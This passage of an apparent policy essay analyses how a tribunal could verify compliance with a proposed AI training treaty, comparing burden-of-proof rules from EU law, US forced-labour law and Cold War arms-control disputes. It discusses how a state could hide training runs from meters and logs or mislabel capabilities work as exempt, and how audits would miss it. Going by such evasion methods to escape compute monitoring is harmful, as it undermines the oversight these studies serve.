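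Article V contains a better model for drafters. States must treat a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so a state knows exactly which document it needs.

Article VII deals with doubt about what chips are doing now. If the technical body judges that current verification methods cannot give sufficient assurance against prohibited use, the state must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or approved instruments must keep checking that it stays off. The complainant doesn't have to prove a breach, and the shutdown is not a finding of guilt. The state bears the cost, which at $2 per chip hour would be about $49,000 a day for the respondent's 1,024 chips.

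Aviation authorities set a good precedent for this in 2019, when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before anyone had finished establishing the cause. But the draft does not define "sufficient assurance", give the state a procedure for contesting the assessment, or set a condition for switching the chips back on. The United States and China can also each veto the assessment to protect their own data centres. Read literally, the clause covers immature verification technology as well as suspicious behaviour, and current tools can't rule out hidden training on a large cluster. The technical body might therefore have to begin by switching off most large clusters or putting inspectors in them permanently. Scher and colleagues accept something close to this.

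A tribunal shouldn't treat an order under Article VII as evidence of an earlier breach, because the order means that the technical body couldn't tell what the chips were being used for, not that it found they were being used for training.

### A presumption based on training compute

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is already presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When the company notifies the Commission that its model has passed or will pass the threshold, it can argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a page on the procedure. The Commission rejects the arguments if the company has not substantiated them well enough.

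The company therefore accepts that it met the threshold but disputes what follows from that. It also has time to prepare. According to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, training takes so much planning and computing power reserved in advance that a company can know before the run ends whether it will pass the threshold.

No provider is publicly known to have contested the presumption. This is weak evidence of how hard it is to rebut, because providers have other reasons not to try. Passing the threshold brings extra duties but does not make the model illegal, and a company that advertises its model as one of the best in the world would struggle to argue that it isn't very capable.

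### TikTok's attempt

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra competition rules on very large platforms called gatekeepers, has been through more disputes. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it has either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Under Article 3(5), a company that meets these thresholds can still argue that, as an exception, it is not a gatekeeper. Noerr's *TikTok remains accountable under the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* (2024) describes this as a protection against false positives.

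ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, did not deny that it passed the thresholds. It argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China, and that TikTok was a challenger to Facebook and Instagram without a secure position. The Commission designated it anyway in September 2023. The General Court dismissed ByteDance's challenge in July 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2024). The judges considered ByteDance's global market value relevant because, together with TikTok's many European users, it reflected the company's financial strength and its potential to make money from those users. They also noted that TikTok had kept growing after rivals launched competing video services.

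Lawyers Week's *CJEU Digital Markets Act the General Court dismisses the action* reports that the Commission made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but that the court found they made no difference. Once the burden of proof has moved to an accused state, it could likewise lose even after showing that the technical body had misread some of its evidence. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice later in 2024, so the General Court's reading of the test may not be final.

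Other companies have rebutted the presumption. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways between businesses and customers, though they met the thresholds. The next year it accepted the same about TikTok's advertising service. Rebutting the presumption is therefore hard but possible, and it helps that the companies hold the relevant data about their own users.

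### Tracing cotton back to the field

A US presumption is much harder to escape. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) presumes that goods involve forced labour if any part of them comes from Xinjiang, China, or from a company on an official list. That list has grown from 20 companies to 187, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion* (2026).

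An importer can overcome the presumption of forced labor in two ways. It can show that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, in which case the presumption doesn't apply. Or it can concede the connection and request an exception, which requires "clear and convincing" evidence that nobody was forced to work. McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026) warn in *New Compliance Tools* that a gap in a single supplier's records can defeat the entire request.

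By March 2024, CBP had granted no exceptions, and no later exception is publicly known. Eric Choy, the official responsible, said that some importers could not agree with CBP on the evidence, while others had dropped the Xinjiang supplier, according to International Trade Today's *CBP* (2024). At least one company could have succeeded but withdrew because an exception requires a public report to Congress. Choy also conceded that in most cases the government could not prove forced labour in the goods it stopped, and that it did not have to prove it.

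The presumption affects a lot of trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026) reports a total of about 42,000 detained shipments, worth $3.9 billion, by March 2026. The Department of Homeland Security's *2025 Updates to the Strategy to Prevent the Importation of Goods* (2025) reported just over 16,000 eight months earlier, worth almost the same amount, so the two reports probably counted different things. McAllister and colleagues report 17,651 detentions between the start of fiscal year 2025 and April 2026. CBP refused entry to 10,959 of those shipments, or 62 per cent.

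| Rule | Trigger | Presumed fact | Attempts to rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | High-impact capabilities | None publicly known |
| Digital Markets Act | Revenue or market value, and number of users | Gatekeeper status | TikTok failed; Gmail, Outlook.com and others succeeded |
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Any input from Xinjiang or a listed company | Forced labour | No exception granted by March 2024 |

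The American law has a defensible purpose. Independent inspectors cannot work freely in Xinjiang, and Congress preferred to stop some innocent goods rather than let in products of forced labour. But the importer needs records from mines, farms and factories that it does not own, and some suppliers have good reasons not to cooperate. A state accused of an unreported training run needs records from a data centre it controls, so its position is closer to Google's when Google defended Gmail.

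### A presumption for training runs

A treaty on AI training could use any of four triggers, but they don't all justify the same conclusion.

| Trigger | What the tribunal should presume | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared computation that a 30% error would put over the limit | Nothing, but the state must document its count | Not applicable; the state supplies a profile of the code, token logs and a timed replay |
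| Unexplained chip time | An unreported training run that would fit into that time | Logs fingerprinted at the time, crash reports, inference records or network readings |
| Missing logs that the treaty required | Training during the gap, if a meter shows that the chips were busy | A backup, or other instruments that covered the same hours |
| Refused inspection | The particular fact that the inspectors wanted to check | Access within a short new deadline, or another test that answers the same question |

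A state that stays just below a limit is complying with it, so presuming a breach there would punish compliance. The respondent's four later runs, at 8×10²² FLOP each, are close enough to the post-training limit to require a documented count, but its pre-training run is not.

Unexplained chip time is a better trigger because a tribunal can use the treaty's reporting threshold to estimate how much of it matters. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 needs about 7,000 hours to perform 10²² FLOP, the threshold in the MIRI draft. The respondent's whole cluster would need just under seven hours. Shorter gaps could still conceal a reportable run at higher utilisation, but it is reasonable not to question them.

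Presuming a violation when a state refuses an inspection would conflict with the MIRI draft as it stands. The draft allows the United States and China to veto a challenge inspection, and it allows an inspected state to object to the inspectors. It would have to remove those rights or specify consequences for using them.

The complainant should still have to prove the trigger with evidence that the respondent can examine, because a state cannot sensibly rebut a suspicion without knowing its basis. Camel Energy, an American importer of car batteries, complains that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) excluded two of its shipments merely "on suspicion", according to Mondaq's *CBP faces legal challenge over exclusion of Camel Energy's battery imports*. The importer says it is not on the official list, though its Chinese parent company is.

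### Moving the trigger

Suppose the technical body reviews a month of power readings from each of 1,000 sites the size of the respondent's, 20 of which had a hidden training run. For each site, it subtracts the hours of declared work from the hours the chips were busy to get the unexplained hours. Sites without a hidden run average 10 unexplained hours, because of restarts and tests. Sites with one average 30, even after their operators disguise part of it. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 hours.

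Suppose also that nine in ten honest states can rebut the presumption, and that one in ten guilty states rebuts it with a false explanation.

| Trigger | Honest sites that must explain | False findings of breach | Hidden runs missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | 302 | 30 | 2 |
| 20 hours | 104 | 10 | 4 |
| 26 hours | 22 | 2 | 8 |
| 34 hours | 1 | Fewer than 1 | 14 |

With a 20-hour trigger, the tribunal would find about 26 breaches, 10 of them wrongly. A 26-hour trigger would remove most of the false findings but miss twice as many hidden runs. Neither result looks acceptable for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but no other trigger would reduce both kinds of error.

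The quality of the rebuttal matters as much as the trigger. If no state could rebut the presumption, just as nobody has obtained an exception under the American forced-labour law, even the 26-hour trigger would produce 22 false findings and only 14 correct ones. Helping honest states keep good records would be a better use of effort than arguing over a few hours in the trigger.

A treaty could also use two thresholds. Above seven unexplained hours a month, the operator would have to explain the difference in a routine statement, without being accused of anything. Most honest sites in this example would have to do so. Above 26 hours, the tribunal would presume an unreported run, and the state would have to persuade it that another explanation was more likely. Requiring the state to provide clear and convincing evidence, as the American law does, would increase false findings for little gain.

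A patient state might hide seven hours of training every month, so the clause should also cover the total across months. Over a year, compliant sites would average 120 unexplained hours, with a standard deviation of about 28 if errors were independent from month to month. Seven hidden hours a month would add 84 hours, raising the expected total to three standard deviations above the compliant average.

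These figures are invented. Before a real treaty penalized unexplained time, the technical body would need perhaps a year of readings to learn how much of it is normal.

### Objections

The most familiar objection, that nobody can prove a negative, holds when a state must show it has no secret chips anywhere, because no list of inspected buildings would ever be complete. But the presumption about chip time applies to a known number of chips over a known period. The respondent has to say what its machines did for 34 hours, and it could answer by identifying any ordinary job they ran. A treaty should therefore limit presumptions to declared sites and leave the burden of proof on a complainant that alleges a hidden site.

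A state that has destroyed its weapons may also lack the records to prove it, as Iraq did. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons and many undeclared chemical ones without the required UN supervision, and it kept few records. For more than a decade it could not account for the missing material. The American and British governments treated that as a sign that the weapons still existed, and invaded in 2003. American investigators then found no stockpiles. Iraq had broken its duty to destroy the weapons under supervision, but its lack of records was poor evidence that it still had them.

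A tribunal should presume only as much from a missing log as the other evidence supports. If the power meter shows that the chips were idle, a lost scheduler log doesn't matter. If the chips were busy, the tribunal should accept weaker surviving evidence from a state that reported the loss the day it happened, before any accusation, than from one that discovered the loss after the complaint arrived. A treaty also can't fairly punish a state for deleting a log that it never had to keep, which would be a problem under the MIRI draft.

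A harder objection is that, under a presumption, a state trying to clear its name may have to show a rival how it trains its models. Daley argues that the problems of verification make one another worse, because limits on what inspectors may see leave doubt that domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand still more access. A presumption adds to this pressure. Redaction may not help. A CBP official said he had received documents that were 80 to 90 per cent blacked out and raised more questions than they answered.

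Independent experts could review the jobs confidentially and report only how many chip-hours each one used and whether it changed any weights, which would protect most of the accused state's secrets. An intelligence agency might still rather lose the case than reveal a secret job to anyone, and a military inference workload would then count as an illegal training run under the treaty. Drafters could let a state keep the content of such a job secret if network readings showed that the chips had not been exchanging updates as they do in training.

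Rivals could abuse a presumption by filing one complaint after another. American importers already face repeated demands for proof. A lawyer who handles forced-labour cases warned that a company might have to submit the same evidence 30 times for the same supply chain, because clearing one shipment does not clear the next. Outside groups also have considerable influence over whom CBP investigates. International Trade Today's *UFLPA Needs Published Rulings Lawyer Argues CBP Defends Risk Modeling* (2023) quotes another trade lawyer, John Foote, who explains that goods with Xinjiang content look the same as other goods, so officials need research by academics and campaigners to choose their targets.

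An AI treaty can avoid much of this abuse by letting the burden of proof shift only on evidence from the technical body's instruments or from records the state had to keep. A complainant could still submit its own intelligence as evidence, but could not use it to shift the burden. Once the tribunal has accepted the state's explanation for a period, it should not reopen that period without new evidence. The treaty still cannot easily prevent a rival's inspectors from tampering with the meter, so the state should have its own sealed meter on the same cables.

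### The 1.4 days

The MIRI draft does not require the respondent to explain the extra time in order to avoid a finding of breach. The assumption in Article II applies only after the complainant has proved that a run took place. Article VII lets the technical body switch off the chips now, but it doesn't establish what they were used for two months ago. If the evidence on the sixth run stays evenly balanced, the complainant loses that charge.

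The tribunal can still draw inferences, as the ICJ did in Corfu Channel. If the 1.4 days were a single block at the hours shown in the whistleblower's copy, and the respondent offered no explanation, the tribunal could reasonably infer that the respondent had something to hide. This would still leave room for reasonable doubt that the job was training, because a state might also want to hide an inference workload.

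The result could be different under the proposed two-trigger clause. The respondent has about 34 unexplained hours, well above the 26-hour trigger, so the tribunal would presume an unreported run above 10²² FLOP. The respondent would need to account for only about 27 of those hours, because a reportable run at 40 per cent utilisation would not fit in the remaining seven. It could do this with records of an inference job, or with logs fingerprinted at the time showing that the five reported runs went slowly, at 38.2 per cent utilisation over 30.5 days. If it had neither and the evidence remained evenly balanced, it would lose.

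A tribunal could not add this clause after the dispute had begun, because neither state would have known it had to keep the records.

The complainant might then try to use a presumed sixth run to trigger the assumption in Article II. It would argue that the respondent had trained without authorisation, and that the approval requirement for runs above 10²² FLOP is one of the limits in Article IV. The respondent would answer that only the bans at 10²⁴ and 10²³ are limits, and that the 10²² threshold just determines which runs need approval. The respondent has the better reading, because Article IV bans training above the two higher numbers and allows it below them with approval. A tribunal that accepted the complainant's argument would presume from a gap in the electricity readings that a state aimed to build superintelligence, though nobody had proved either the run or the aim.

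## Proving what a run was for

The respondent says that the limits don't apply because its model is for medicine. Article IV of the MIRI draft allows exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, among other things, but gives no test for whether a run belongs to one of these fields.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo some useful AI, though the exceptions reduce that loss. But the same chips and methods can be used for both permitted and prohibited training. Trial-and-error training works the same way whether it teaches a model to reason through a hard diagnosis or to debug software, and some of the skill probably carries over. A safety team that wants to know whether a model can break into computers needs a practice network and a program that scores the attempts. A developer can use the same network and program to train a model to break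 in. Power meters and current sensors can't show what a training run is for, because at best they distinguish training from inference.

Governments have argued about purpose before. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what a radar was for, and in the 2010s the United States and Russia disagreed about a missile. No court heard either dispute, but enough of the evidence is now public to ask what a court could have decided.

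### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972) restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither side could hope to attack and then block the other's retaliation. A nationwide defence would need large radars, which take years to build, so Article VI allowed each side to deploy new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect an incoming attack but is badly placed to guide a defence of the interior.

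A companion text, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), restricted large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. It banned any whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million, except for certain purposes. One permitted purpose was tracking objects in space, and a radar built for that could stand anywhere and face in any direction.

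In mid-1983 American intelligence found a large phased-array radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. It faced northeast, across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The White House's *Report to the Congress on Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (January 1984) found that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty because of its location, orientation and capability.

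*The ABM Treaty and National Security*, a 1990 book that strongly supports the treaty, sets out the physical evidence. The main transmitter and receiver buildings sloped at an angle suited to targets coming over the horizon. The design resembled that of eight other new Soviet early-warning radars, and the site filled a large gap in their coverage. Nobody had given a convincing reason to build a space-tracking radar of that design in that place.

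The Reagan administration also made a more serious charge, that the radar and other Soviet activities might be preparations for a nationwide missile defence. The physical evidence for this was much weaker. The radar reportedly operated at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency modern radars use to guide interceptors. A radar at such a low frequency is good at spotting distant missiles, but it tracks them less accurately, and nuclear explosions easily blind it.

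On 5 September 1987, three Democratic members of Congress visited the site with four staff members and two scientists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they spent four hours there, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They found a shoddy building, at least two years from completion, with no sign of protection against a nuclear blast. Most floors had ordinary windows, and the station relied on outside power. The visitors concluded that the station did not violate the treaty "at this time".

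Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, told Congress that the visit had not changed the assessment at all, because the radar was still a large phased-array radar in the wrong place, facing the wrong way. He was right about the charge concerning its location and direction. The building's fragile windows are good evidence that nobody meant to run a nuclear battle from it, but they don't affect whether an early-warning radar is allowed in central Siberia.

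The visitors' "at this time" had some basis in the treaty, however. The treaty forbade states to "deploy" early-warning radars, and these were empty shells. Its list of missile-defence components expressly includes those under construction, but the rule on early-warning radars has no such wording. A court could have held that construction was not yet deployment. That would have been a poor reading, because such radars take years to build and each side could then have lawfully finished the slow part.

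In 1985 the Soviet government offered to stop building its radar if the United States gave up its own early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain. The Soviet government considered those radars illegal, while the United States said they were modernised versions of old ones. In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a pause in construction. Reagan complained that the remaining work was indoors, so outsiders could hardly check whether it had stopped.

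In 1988 Moscow moved the Krasnoyarsk radar station from the military to the Academy of Sciences, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* reported. It also proposed making the station an international centre for space research, which would have given the building a permitted use after the fact. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* argued that the location was a violation with or without the electronics.

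Soviet officials knew this. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note, later published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Americans had received numerous explanations about monitoring space and disputed them. Eleven months later, six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. *Considerations* is mostly about what Moscow might get in exchange for the radar, and it does not defend the space-tracking story. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

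The defence minister and the General Staff apparently chose an inland site because it was cheaper than a lawful one in the far north, which had brutal weather and no infrastructure. This account comes from the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which relies on a book by two former Soviet experts who took part in the negotiations. Krepon calls the cover story "not entirely false", presumably because a radar that can track warheads through space can also track satellites.

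By early 1984, a court could have ruled against the Soviet Union on the charge about the radar's location. Satellite pictures showed where the radar was and which way it faced, and its resemblance to the other eight radars made early warning by far the most likely purpose. The burden of proof would have depended on which text the United States relied on. Under Article VI, the United States would have had to prove that the radar was for early warning. Under the agreed statement, a radar of that size was illegal unless an exception applied, so the Soviet Union would have had to prove that it was for tracking objects in space. The court should have rejected the charge about a nationwide defence, at the latest after the 1987 visit. If somebody had leaked Katayev's note, it would have removed any remaining doubt about the location charge.

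### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Missiles for ships and aircraft were legal. Engineers often test those on land, so the treaty allowed launches from a fixed launcher at a test site if the state did not intend to base the missile on the ground. A flight of 1,000 kilometres could therefore be a lawful test of a naval missile or an illegal test of a land-based one.

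In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press statement from late 2018, Coats said that Russia had exploited this exception. It first tested the 9M729, a cruise missile, from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each series of tests could pass as lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher. The manufacturer was also developing similar missiles that the treaty allowed, and Coats thought Russia had expected tests of those missiles at the same site to hide the violation.

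As The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains, the short flights did not make the missile legal because the treaty limited a missile's range capability, which the long flights had already demonstrated. Russia therefore broke the treaty as soon as it put the missile on a mobile launcher, no matter how far the missile flew from that launcher.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the United States privately gave Russia details including the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. The United States did not publish the tracking data. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the tests. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, since a precise flight record might reveal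 which satellite, radar or informant had supplied it. But the secrecy left outsiders with little more than an American summary. In November 2018 the Dutch government said it could confirm the violation from its own information, though it did not publish that information either.

The treaty's commission met in November 2016 and December 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service, both sides raised complaints at the 2016 meeting and made no progress. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported that an American official, Christopher Ford, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in November 2017. By Coats's account, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after that. Russia said the range was legal, and it never answered questions about the launches from the fixed launcher.

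On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry held a display about its 9M729 missile at a military theme park near Moscow. Just over 20 foreign military officials attended, none of them from a NATO country, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, 20 below the banned range. According to *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) by Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, a cutaway diagram showed virtually the same engine and fuel tank as in an older missile, the 9M728, for which Russia claimed a range of 490 kilometres. Russia attributed the new missile's extra 53 centimetres of length to a larger warhead and a different guidance system.

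If the diagram was accurate, this was a strong defence, because a missile with the same fuel and engine but a bigger warhead should not fly much farther than its predecessor. But the guests saw only a launch container and a drawing, and could not tell from either how much fuel was inside the missile. Independent engineers could have opened a missile, measured its tank and run its engine on a test stand, but they would still have needed evidence that it was the same model Russia had fired from the fixed launcher.

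In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, Russia suspended its own participation, and the treaty ended that August. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, an American compliance report that year cited Russia's earlier overtures against the treaty as context for the violation. Krepon suspects, though he admits he is speculating, that the Russian General Staff wanted back what Gorbachev had given away. Such a motive is weak evidence of a violation, because governments comply with many treaties they dislike.

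A court could not have found a violation while Russia was using only the fixed launcher, because those flights were consistent with a naval missile. Once the mobile tests began, proving a violation required showing that both launchers had fired the same missile. With the American tracking data, and perhaps photographs of both launchers, judges in a closed session might have found a violation by 2015, when Coats says the test programme was complete. On the public record alone, they should have held the charge unproven. Russia's silence about the long flights was suspicious, but the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had given judges good reason to want more than a summary of the evidence.

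### Radars, missiles and models

Daley thinks arms control offers a method for reasoning about AI verification but not a strategic parallel, because some of the old treaties depended on rivals accepting parity, which they may not do in an AI race. The physical parallel is also limited, because the relevant properties of radars and missiles stay fixed. A radar stands in one place for years, and its position restricts what it can do. A missile's range is hidden, but it is set when the missile is built, so a test is still informative months later.

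A model has no such fixed function. Its owner can use the same weights to answer a doctor's question and to write training code, and can redirect the model with a few days of further training. The respondent's later runs took 2.3 days each. The respondent can also rewrite the files that record its original intent, unless somebody fingerprinted them at the time.

A laser at the Soviet test range of Sary Shagan may be a closer comparison, because its work took place indoors. The US Defense Department described it as believed capable of attacking satellites. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* suggests that the building's five-megawatt power consumption and large beam-pointing mirror contributed to the alarm. American visitors in 1989 found a 20-kilowatt laser and a set of much smaller ones, used for research on tracking aircraft and satellites. The largest American weapon laser was about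 a hundred times as powerful. Analysts had badly misjudged the laser's purpose by inferring it from the building's electricity supply.

Looking inside settled that argument because the laser was too weak to destroy a satellite, whatever its owner intended. A visit to a data centre would be less conclusive, since the same chips could be training any kind of model. Inspectors could get a similarly clear answer only if the model itself was narrow. For example, a network that takes in X-ray images and returns the probability of a fracture cannot write software, so inspectors would not need to establish its developer's intent. The respondent trained a language model with 35 billion weights, so the purpose of its run remains an open question.

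The 9M729 case suggests that a tribunal should compare records that look harmless separately. For example, a state might get permission to train a medical model and later install an approved model in an AI research laboratory. If both files contain the same weights, the laboratory is using the model that was permitted for medicine, and the training permission is inconsistent with the laboratory approval.

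### Signs of purpose

| Sign | What would support a medical purpose | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Medical papers, patient records, clinical guidelines | Nearly all large language models learn mostly from general text |
| Reward tasks | Programs that score diagnoses or treatment plans | Medical research also needs mathematics and programming |
| Evaluations run | Regular comparison with doctors' answers | A careful developer also tests for dangerous skills; a dishonest one may not record revealing tests |
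| Staffing | Doctors, hospital partners, experts on medical regulation | A real medical team can share a model with a secret one |
| Later use | Hospitals use the model | Someone else may be using a copy |

The respondent's training data could not have been mainly medical papers. PubMed Central, the American government's free archive, holds more than ten million articles. At 8,000 tokens each, that is about 80 billion tokens, or 2.4 per cent of the 3.33 trillion used in pre-training. But an honest medical developer would also have needed a great deal of general text, so finding it in the training data proves little about the run's purpose.

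The text written by the older model is more revealing, because the respondent chose what to ask for. If that model used 100 billion weights for each token, 2×10²³ FLOP would have produced about a trillion tokens, nearly a third of the pre-training data. A tribunal should ask for the prompts. If many of them requested invented case histories, that would support the medical claim, but the respondent would find it hard to explain a large number of exercises in writing faster training code.

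Reward tasks are probably the best evidence of what a run was for. In trial-and-error training, a scoring program determines which behaviour the developer strengthens, and an expert can read that program. A respondent could describe a programming task in medical vocabulary, but the program would still give points for code that runs faster. If even a tenth of the computation in the respondent's four later runs went to AI research tasks, that would be 3.2×10²² FLOP, three times the amount at which a separate run needs approval.

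The tests that a developer runs during training show which capabilities it wanted to track. A team that tested every checkpoint on AI research but only the last one on diagnosis should have to explain why. Experts may separately test what the finished model can do.

A respondent can much more easily arrange its staff list to suggest a permitted purpose. From the 1970s, the Soviet organisation Biopreparat employed thousands of biologists and made medicines and vaccines, while some of its institutes developed biological weapons. The civilian work was a good cover because it was real. A tribunal that found forty doctors on the respondent's payroll would know that the respondent did some medical work, but not that the respondent had no other use for the model.

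Finding the model in use at an AI laboratory would be strong evidence of the run's purpose, as the mobile launcher was for the 9M729 missile. Its absence from hospitals after two months means very little, because hospitals and medical regulators are slow. A forbidden use also doesn't prove that the developer planned it from the start, since someone may have stolen the weights or the government may have changed its mind.

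Documents written before the dispute can resolve some of these doubts. The writer of a budget request or grant application has to explain why the work is worth paying for, and usually isn't thinking about a tribunal. Katayev's note shows how frank such documents can be, and how long they can stay secret.

A treaty can also use quantity as evidence of purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention allows small amounts of dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as developing vaccines, but it would not allow a tonne of anthrax. An AI treaty could likewise make a state justify the computation it requests for a medical model. If comparable models needed 10²² FLOP of post-training, the state would need a good explanation for requesting thirty times as much.

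### Capabilities research and other research

Tribunals would face a wider version of this problem if a treaty restricted only the research that makes AI more capable. Dean and Larsen's plan to shift companies' computing away from capabilities work depends on the same distinction, but they admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many edge cases.

Their category includes running experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. It also includes safety research that makes models more capable as a side effect. They consider the exact definition less important than making sure a company can't use its exempt computing to advance capabilities much.

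This replaces purpose with effect, which would appeal to a judge because nobody has to establish what a researcher intended. But the effects of research often appear later. Suppose a team studies a model's internal workings to detect deception and discovers that a third of the calculations are unnecessary, which makes training cheaper for everyone. A tribunal that judged the project by this result would condemn people who could not have foreseen it. It could instead judge the project by what they could reasonably have expected, but then it would partly be asking again what they were trying to do.

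The two proposals would also classify the respondent's model differently. Dean and Larsen count training a more capable model as capabilities work, even if the model treats cancer patients. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could exempt it. Neither choice is a mistake. Dean and Larsen want to slow capabilities in general and can tolerate some lost medical progress. But treaty drafters have to choose before a court applies the treaty.

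Logs will not always show whether a job was permitted or prohibited. A sample entry in Dean and Larsen's proposal, for a research job of 12,400 chip-hours, lists both evaluation code and environments for trial-and-error training. An auditor could not tell from this entry alone whether the company was testing a model or improving it.

Dean and Larsen would have AI systems and people classify the jobs together, and a third party check the result. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computation it used. If 10 per cent of the exempt computation was mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96 per cent of the time. But if readers could recognise only one mislabelled project in five from its description, the chance of catching any would fall to about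 45 per cent. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the attacks that worry them most and warn that it can happen without deliberate deception. A manager under pressure to meet a target will tend to resolve edge cases in the company's favour.

Drafters could avoid some of these arguments by listing forbidden acts. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", which sounds like a rule about intentions. During the negotiations, the American delegation named acts that would count, including firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a long-range missile, or to an altitude unsuited to intercepting aircraft. The American and Soviet governments agreed on a definition in 1978, after the Americans had questioned the use of Soviet air-defence radars during missile-defence tests. The Reagan administration still suspected violations of the ban in 1987, but by 1990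 the Bush administration acknowledged that it knew of no violations of the agreed definition.

A comparable list for AI could include rewarding a model for improving training code, testing its checkpoints repeatedly on AI research, and giving it control of experiments on a training cluster. An inspector could look for each of these in files and logs. The list would cover some innocent projects, such as safety evaluations, which would still need permission. The technical body would also have to update the list as methods changed, but developers would at least know in advance which activities were restricted.

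### The claimed medical exemption

An exception needs the technical body's authorisation. If the respondent can't produce that authorisation, its defence fails, even if the model only reads X-ray reports. The inspectors' consent is not a substitute, because they consented only to five runs that were reported as within the limits.

A state that did not apply before a run might argue that the technical body would have agreed if asked. The tribunal should reject this argument, because the body could also have refused, allowed less computation or attached conditions. A state should not be able to skip the application and then get the most generous answer from judges who know less about AI than the body does.

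If the respondent produces an authorisation, the tribunal must compare the runs with its terms. Suppose the only purpose it states is "medical technology". The judges should start with the scoring programs and the prompts, which the respondent could not easily have staged if the inspectors saw them before the runs began. They should not demand that every token be medical, because no useful language model could meet that standard. If all four later runs rewarded medical answers, the exemption should cover them, and the pre-training run doesn't need it because that run is below its limit. If one run rewarded improvements to AI training code, the exemption should not cover that run, even if the others were medical.

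The medical claim may also hurt the respondent, because it supports the complainant's argument that the later runs were post-training and are subject to the lower limit. If the respondent fails to produce an authorisation, it will have strengthened the most serious charge against it without gaining anything.

The exemption cannot cover the alleged sixth run, because the respondent denies that the run took place and so cannot plausibly claim it had permission for it.

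Drafters could spare a later tribunal most of this work by making each authorisation specific. An authorisation could name the data sources, the reward tasks, the maximum FLOP and the data centres where the finished model may run. The tribunal would then compare the files with the authorisation, and would need evidence of intent only if the authorisation did not cover the point or the respondent had lied to get it.

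## When experts disagree about what a model can do

Without a medical authorisation, the respondent would be in a weak position if the complainant also alleged that the respondent's model can do AI research. The limits in the MIRI draft depend on FLOP, so proof of that ability would not decide whether the five runs broke them. It could still support a charge under the draft's Article I that the respondent had materially advanced toward superintelligence. Such proof would decide the case under a treaty that banned the capability itself.

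Article XIII of the draft lets the technical body require evaluations of models that states have trained in declared runs. The body chooses the methods and may update them. It uses the results to help judge whether the agreement's thresholds need changing, but the article does not make a worrying result a breach.

Suppose experts for both sides have tested the respondent's final checkpoint on the same 50 programming tasks from AI research.

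| | Respondent's experts | Complainant's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | One | Ten, with the best counted |
| Time for each attempt | One hour | Eight hours |
| Software around the model | A command line | A command line, web search and a program that plans and checks the work |
| Extra training | None | 500 worked examples |
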